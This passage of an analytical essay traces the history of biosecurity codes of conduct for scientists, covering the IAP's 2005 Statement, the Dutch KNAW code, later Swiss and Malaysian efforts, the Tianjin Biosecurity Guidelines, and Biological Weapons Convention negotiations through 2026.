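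Rappert's *Codes of conduct and biological weapons* (2007) was the first systematic review of these efforts. He proposed criteria for judging "universal" codes and the codes of scientific societies, applied them to the work done so far, and reached a mixed assessment. He advised people to think carefully about what they wanted from codes and how they could achieve it in practice. By 2011 he had concluded that discussing codes mattered more than the codes themselves, because it built shared agendas and made later joint projects possible. On that view, a vague text can still be useful if it brings the right people together, though this is a much smaller benefit than the one governments had in mind in 2001.

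### What the academies did

The IAP surveyed its members twice, in 2006 and again about a year later. The summary of the second survey, dated 30 January 2008, records replies from 21 of the 94 members, 11 of which had not answered the first survey. Part of the purpose was to prompt academies that had not yet endorsed the Statement, and two decided to endorse it as a result. The summary does not name them, but they may be among the four late applicants that the IAP mentions above its list.

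Van der Bruggen reports that most of the academies that replied had taken some initiative, usually only by posting the Statement on their websites. Academies as a whole had probably done less, since those with nothing to report had little reason to fill in a questionnaire.

A few academies had done more. Poland's had organised a conference on dual use, and Israel's reported that legislation on dangerous biological agents was in preparation. Albania's listed a conference on genetically modified organisms, which suggests that it understood "biosecurity" differently from the IAP. Some respondents explained the lack of activity. One commented that most African countries do not rank the threat highly because they are not involved in making such weapons.

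The Dutch code is the only national code from these years with a documented history, but it may not have been the only one. Van der Bruggen wrote that only the Netherlands took up the development of a national code, and Rappert, writing in 2011, also knew of only the Dutch one. However, van der Bruggen's own appendix lists "code of conduct developed" under the Zimbabwe Academy of Sciences and records a national code in preparation in Senegal. The Zimbabwean text may have been a draft or a general code of research ethics, but the entry is too brief to tell.

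### The Dutch code

Van der Bruggen thinks a "painful history" made both the Dutch government and Dutch scientists alert to the destructive use of research. In the 1970s the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan worked for Dutch universities and companies, and Pakistan later built its bomb with technology taken from one of those companies, URENCO.

After the 2005 meetings, the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science asked the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) to write a biosecurity code. KNAW set up a working group and, to advise it, a focus group of researchers and policymakers. Most focus group members knew about biosafety but had never considered deliberate misuse. They worried that new measures would slow research, restrict publication, add bureaucracy and make it harder to exchange biological agents with colleagues abroad. The working group tried to reassure them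 that the code would not prescribe new rules and was mainly meant to raise awareness.

KNAW published the code in the second half of 2007. Despite the reassurance, it has a section headed "Rules of conduct", and several of them go well beyond the IAP's principles:

- Researchers and funders should screen projects for dual use, both at the application stage and while the work is under way. If they find any, they should weigh the expected results against the risks. The IAP had asked scientists to bear consequences in mind, with no procedure for doing so.
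- They should reduce the risk that publishing dual-use results will contribute to misuse.
- People should report any "finding or suspicion" of misuse, a much lower threshold than the IAP's awareness of a treaty violation. Institutions should take whistleblowers seriously and make sure they do not suffer for reporting.
- Institutions should protect e-mails, telephone calls and stored data about potential dual-use research. They should also screen staff, visitors, transporters and the recipients of materials.

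The code also applies to companies, funders, publishers and website administrators, whereas the IAP had addressed only scientists. The IAP told scientists to refuse research with only harmful consequences, but the Dutch code is softer on this point and contains no explicit duty to refuse anything. It also leaves open what should happen when the risks outweigh the expected results.

Van der Bruggen himself worried that the screening rules could harm innocent applicants. He imagined a student from the Middle East who applies to a European laboratory to fight disease at home, but whom the staff see only as a possible terrorist. In a similar real case, the Dutch government had barred Iranian students and researchers from some nuclear laboratories and courses, and in January 2009 KNAW's president asked it to withdraw the restriction. A code that asks laboratories to vet people could encourage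 the same suspicion, particularly if it gives no criteria for doing so.

To keep the code from being forgotten, KNAW organised debates and workshops with the ministry and produced audiovisual material. It also hoped that the national group of biosafety officers would help laboratories apply the code. Van der Bruggen says the drafting debates had begun to raise awareness, though still in "a rather small circle of scientists". Rappert was more sceptical. He classed the Dutch text as a set of provisions from which research organisations and companies could write their own codes, and he could not tell whether any had done so. KNAW had passed on to laboratories the details that the IAP had left to the academies.

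### Codes return to the agenda

In September 2006 the IAP, the Royal Society and ICSU held a workshop in London on scientific developments relevant to the treaty, with experts from 23 countries. Some participants thought that "simply reaffirming codes of conduct" did nothing to clarify their scope and meaning, according to *Developments in Codes of Conduct Since 2005* (2008), a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's secretariat. They wanted more effort to teach scientists about dual use and to involve them in writing codes.

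The Second International Forum on Biosecurity, which the IAP helped organise in Budapest in spring 2008, produced more concrete proposals. One working group wanted the IAP to set up a task force to develop a clearinghouse for teaching materials. Another wanted a new IAP statement on models for overseeing dual-use research, which the 2005 statement had covered in the least detail. According to van der Bruggen, the IAP's Biosecurity Working Group took the second idea seriously but lacked the means to act on it. An African workshop planned for that year was also postponed, although the Chinese Academy of Sciences held one in December.

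Governments had decided in 2006 to look at codes again, and the IAP received an invitation to the Meeting of Experts in August 2008. Codes were no longer the only topic, and came last in an agenda item that began with oversight, education and awareness raising. The Support Unit's paper shows little progress in three years. It describes the Statement, the Dutch code, a code of ethics from the International Union of Microbiological Societies, and a Korean society's code that did not specifically mention biosecurity or biological weapons. UNESCO, the UN's science and education agency, had held consultations in six cities on ethics for scientists, but its executive board then only encouraged further consultation. As in 2005, the States Parties had no mandate to negotiate, and the 2008 meetings produced no international code. Rappert found that only several states had reported introducing relevant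 codes at home.

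## How the Statement has been cited and succeeded, 2010 to 2026

Several works that cite the Statement after 2010 share authors. Malcolm Dando, who ran the 2005 seminars with Rappert, worked with Tatyana Novossiolova and others on the 2021 paper about an aspirational code. Dando also co-wrote a 2022 article on risky virology, and Novossiolova co-wrote a 2016 article on microbial collections. Both already specialised in biosecurity, so their citations are poor evidence that the Statement had reached ordinary biologists.

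### What later writers used it for

The article by Smith, Martin and Novossiolova (2016) in *Microorganisms* is for people who run collections of bacteria, fungi and other microbes. It describes the Statement as a possible basis for codes of conduct, in one sentence of a passage about progress on biosecurity education that also covers American training institutes and two Bradford textbooks. The placement is fair because, under the third principle, scientists should teach the rules, though the Statement contains no teaching material.

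The practical part of the article relies on other documents. The European network of collections it describes took its rules from 2007 guidelines by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and from a 2013 code written for collections. Its own list of measures includes screening staff and visitors, accounting for materials and preparing for incidents. Curators need this kind of detail, which the IAP had left to others.

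The 2022 article *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* uses the Statement more ambitiously. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, and the article covers experiments that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible or more virulent. Nariyoshi Shinomiya, Dando and three colleagues argue that such work did little to help against COVID-19, since vaccine developers worked from the virus's genome sequence. They also found no evidence that gain-of-function experiments had helped to predict epidemic strains or select vaccine strains. They conclude that the risks now look clearer and the benefits smaller. In support, they reprint all five principles and quote the duty to refuse research with only harmful consequences.

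That duty does not support their conclusion. They credit gain-of-function work with showing that bat coronaviruses other than the SARS virus can infect humans, although they think the result was predictable. Research with even a small benefit does not have only harmful consequences. Later they paraphrase the IAP as opposing research that "can only cause harm and cannot be proven beneficial". The second half is strictly redundant, but it suggests that researchers must prove a benefit, which the IAP never asked of them.

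The article contains a better basis for its argument in the 2016 finding by the NSABB, the American biosecurity advisory board, that some studies should not go ahead because their potential benefits do not justify their potential risks. The IAP left out this weighing of risk against benefit. Shinomiya and colleagues do not want a blanket ban, either. They want each institution's ethics committee to set criteria for approving such experiments, and they cite a 2021 index in which 94% of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research.

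Wain-Hobson, who also opposes these experiments, uses the Statement to criticise the academies. In a 2024 essay for Biosafety Now, he calls it "virtually unknown to biologists" and complains that academies could have used it to educate scientists in their own countries. He cites no survey, but the claim is easy to believe because most of the academies that answered the IAP had done little more than post the text on their websites.

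Wain-Hobson's complaint goes further than the Statement's text supports. The third principle assigns the duty to teach to scientists, and the academies promised nothing when they endorsed it, so they broke no commitment. Still, it is awkward for an academy to endorse the view that every scientist should spread this information and then spread so little of it. He also suggests that funders add a box to grant applications next to the words "I promise to do no harm". He expects nearly everyone to tick it, so it would screen out almost no one, but it would remind every applicant of the first principle.

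### Codes that resemble the Statement

The Swiss Academy of Sciences set out to write a national code after a 2012 dispute over experiments with H5N1 bird flu. The eight documents that Oeschger and Jenal compared for this project include the Statement, the Dutch code, and texts from an Italian national committee, two German research organisations and a group of British funders. Many of them share the idea that scientists should prevent or minimise harm from their results, including misuse by others. Under the supporting rules, scientists should routinely assess their own projects, modify research to reduce risks, report and document risks, follow regulations and safe practices, protect sensitive material and data, and educate others and act as role models.

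The Statement covers the rules on safe practice, education and role models, and it asks scientists to consider consequences. It does not mention modifying a project, documenting risks or protecting data. Other codes had therefore supplied some of the steps it leaves out between considering harm and refusing the work. Oeschger and Jenal do not say whether any of those codes drew on the Statement.

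The Swiss academy then held discussions with 46 scientists and showed them a compilation of the eight documents' contents. Most doubted that a code would be useful. Many disliked the "restrictive and negative tone", and many asked how anyone would enforce a code. Some wanted a text about values, while others wanted more concrete rules. Graduate students said that their courses had not covered misuse, and only one of more than 30 institutes reportedly had guidelines for responsible behaviour. The academy gave up on the code and published a brochure for discussion instead.

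The group was small and not chosen to represent Swiss biology, but the result is discouraging for the IAP's plan, which depended on local communities wanting to write codes. Here an academy offered to lead the work and the scientists declined, though almost all of them favoured raising awareness of the subject and continuing to discuss it.

Malaysia's draft national code of conduct for biosecurity looks most like a direct descendant of the Statement. Participants discussed the draft at a workshop in 2015, and Kalidasan and Theva Das (2021) summarise it under ten headings in *Is Malaysia Ready for Human Gene Editing*. Three of these, "safety and security", "education and information" and "accountability and oversight", together repeat the titles of four of the IAP's five principles. A fourth, "raising awareness", is close to the title of the remaining principle.

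The draft's content also resembles the IAP Statement's. In their summary, the safety rule applies to scientists "working with pathogenic organisms or dangerous toxins", which is almost exactly the IAP's phrase. A scientist who "becomes aware of activities that breach" the BWC must report them to the appropriate authorities and agencies. Other parts are closer to the Dutch code. They cover suspicions of misuse, protect people who report them, restrict access to data about dual use, and call for screening of dual-use products before shipment.

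So much shared wording is unlikely to be a coincidence. Malaysia's academy had endorsed the Statement in 2005, and the Dutch government's 2008 paper on its code included the five principles as an annex, so the drafters could have found both models in one document. However, Kalidasan and Theva Das show only a likeness and do not name the draft's sources, so its descent from these models is only a good guess. They also describe the text as a draft, so it is not evidence that Malaysian laboratories adopted the principles.

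### The Tianjin Guidelines

The closest thing to an international successor to the Statement came from governments. At the BWC's 2016 review conference, China and Pakistan submitted a model code of conduct for biological scientists, written by scholars at Tianjin University, and they submitted another paper in 2018. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, the university and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security then worked with the IAP to turn the model code into guiding principles, with most of the work taking place from January 2021. The IAP had made the same change before issuing its 2005 Statement, which began as a proposed code.

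The three organisations stayed in close contact with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry while developing the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists. Peter McGrath, the IAP's coordinator, drafted and edited parts of the text. About 20 international experts reviewed drafts at two online workshops in April and May 2021, and members of the IAP's Biosecurity Working Group, including its chair, Ann Arvin, took part.

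The IAP endorsed the Guidelines that summer. Academies had signed the 2005 Statement individually, but this time members of a committee on statements reviewed the text and the Steering Committee approved it. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Biological Weapons Convention should endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* states that the organisation has more than 140 member academies, but the endorsement does not show how many had read or agreed with the Guidelines.

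China and Pakistan's paper *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021) gives the full text of the guidelines. Their ten principles compare with the Statement's as follows.

| Tianjin principle | What it asks | Closest match in the Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical standards | Respect human life and social ethics; use biology for peaceful purposes; guard against misuse, including harm to the environment | Awareness |
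| Laws and norms | Know and obey the law; help to improve it | Education and information, for knowing the law |
| Responsible conduct of research | Prevent misconduct; be aware of possible weapons uses; prevent misuse of products, data, expertise and equipment | Awareness, in part |
| Respect for research participants | Protect the welfare of human and non-human subjects | None |
| Research process management | Identify and manage risks; consider biosecurity at all stages; set up oversight and operational rules | Awareness, safety and security, and oversight, in part |
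| Education and training | Keep scientists trained in laws and norms; involve the social and human sciences; repeat ethics training regularly | Education and information |
| Research findings dissemination | Balance the benefits of publishing against the harm | None |
| Public engagement | Explain benefits and risks; answer public concerns; advocate peaceful uses | None |
| Role of institutions | Monitor, assess and reduce risks; set up training | None |
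| International cooperation | Share good practice; offer help against biological threats | None |

The Guidelines' most useful additions concern institutions and risk assessment. The Statement placed duties on scientists, whereas the Guidelines also address research institutes, funders, regulators and journals. A footnote extends the word "scientists" to people who fund, manage or oversee biological work. The Guidelines also require risk assessment throughout a project and a system for doing it.

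The Guidelines omit two of the Statement's firmest requirements. They contain no duty to refuse research, even research with only harmful consequences, and no duty to raise concerns about violations of the BWC. They also drop the title "Accountability".

In the hypothetical vaccine laboratory, the postdoctoral researcher with an unexpected result would be better off under the Guidelines. Under them, her university should already have a procedure for responding to new risks, and she and the journal should weigh the benefits of publication against the dangers. But if she found a colleague secretly making a weapon, only the Statement would tell her to raise it with the authorities.

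Neither China and Pakistan's paper nor the IAP's announcement explains these omissions. The drafters probably left both duties out so that every government would accept the text. The States Parties had included neither duty in the paragraphs they agreed in 2005, and a duty to report violations is particularly sensitive for governments because the violation might be their own. The drafters may also have expected national codes to cover reporting.

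It is hard to say how far the Guidelines derive from the Statement. The IAP's announcement traces them to the 2016 paper and does not mention the 2005 Statement. Both documents use the phrase "special responsibility" for scientists, but the phrase is common. The IAP and its Working Group link the two documents more clearly than the wording does.

The Guidelines are voluntary, though the IAP's announcement says that scientists and institutions are "expected to follow" them. The Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* reports that the Chinese ambassador, Li Song, presented the text at a BWC meeting in September 2021. The IAP promoted the Guidelines with a flyer in July 2022. Later that year, China and Pakistan asked the BWC review conference to endorse them and to have states share their experience of promoting them, with a report to the next conference. The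 United States also supported endorsement, but the conference ended without it. The use of the Guidelines is much harder to document than their promotion, and without the proposed exchange, states have no agreed way to find out which laboratories have adopted any part of them.

### The case for one short code

In 2021 Dando and colleagues proposed a single short aspirational code under the BWC. It would form the top layer of Rappert's matrix, above more detailed codes for particular fields and laboratories.

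A short code agreed under the treaty would have some advantages. The academies could speak only for science, whereas this code would have the authority of both science and governments if scientists helped to write it. It would also be easier to teach and remember than ten paragraphs. Some of the Swiss scientists who rejected a formal code suggested a one-sentence commitment, comparable to the Hippocratic Oath, to take responsibility towards society.

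A very short code would have drawbacks familiar from the 2005 Statement. It would give even less help than the Statement to someone facing a difficult decision, and its value would depend on others writing the detailed layers, which few had done. It would also need the consent of every State Party, and governments have had trouble agreeing even on how to refer to an existing voluntary text.

### Governments in 2025 and 2026

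The 2022 review conference created a Working Group, open to all States Parties, to propose ways of strengthening the treaty. The group works by consensus and covers much more than codes, including verification. According to CBW Events (2025), which reports on BWC meetings, delegations in August 2025 broadly agreed on promoting a culture of responsibility in science but differed over whether the text should refer specifically to codes of conduct.

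The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), issued by its chairman that October, encouraged states to promote "a culture of responsibility" among professionals through voluntary codes, bioethics education and tools for raising awareness. Smith and colleagues record that the 2011 review conference had already agreed on almost the same language.

The draft's proposal for an international education network was more practical. The network could develop free teaching materials, much as the Budapest forum had wanted the IAP to do in 2008, and organise exchanges of students and teachers. This would address ignorance of the treaty, a concern since before the Statement, without requiring anyone to agree on a code first.

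In the draft, states "welcome" the Tianjin Guidelines as "one of the useful models" for voluntary use, which was already weaker than the endorsement China and Pakistan had requested. In December 2025, the United States said it could not agree to a paragraph that named only these guidelines. CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) cites this reversal as an example of how domestic political changes affect positions in Geneva.

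One way to meet the American objection was to name other texts. The Statement was an obvious candidate, since the American and Chinese academies had both endorsed it and the US delegation had welcomed it in 2005. CBW Events does not record anyone suggesting it.

By August 2026 the draft said only that states "acknowledge" the Guidelines. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States then proposed deleting the sentence, and Iran preferred to "take note" of the Guidelines. China replied that earlier drafts had used "endorse" and that it could accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". The dispute seems to have had little to do with the content of the ten principles for scientists. In 2005 governments had also weakened a non-binding text on codes, but they had argued about its content.

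The treaty's secretariat circulated another revision of the draft report on 27 August. By its count, delegations had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally, though sanctions and other contentious issues remained open. The Working Group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its report would go to the review conference in 2027. The passages delegations have accepted are provisional, and no state has to stand by them unless every state agrees on the whole report.
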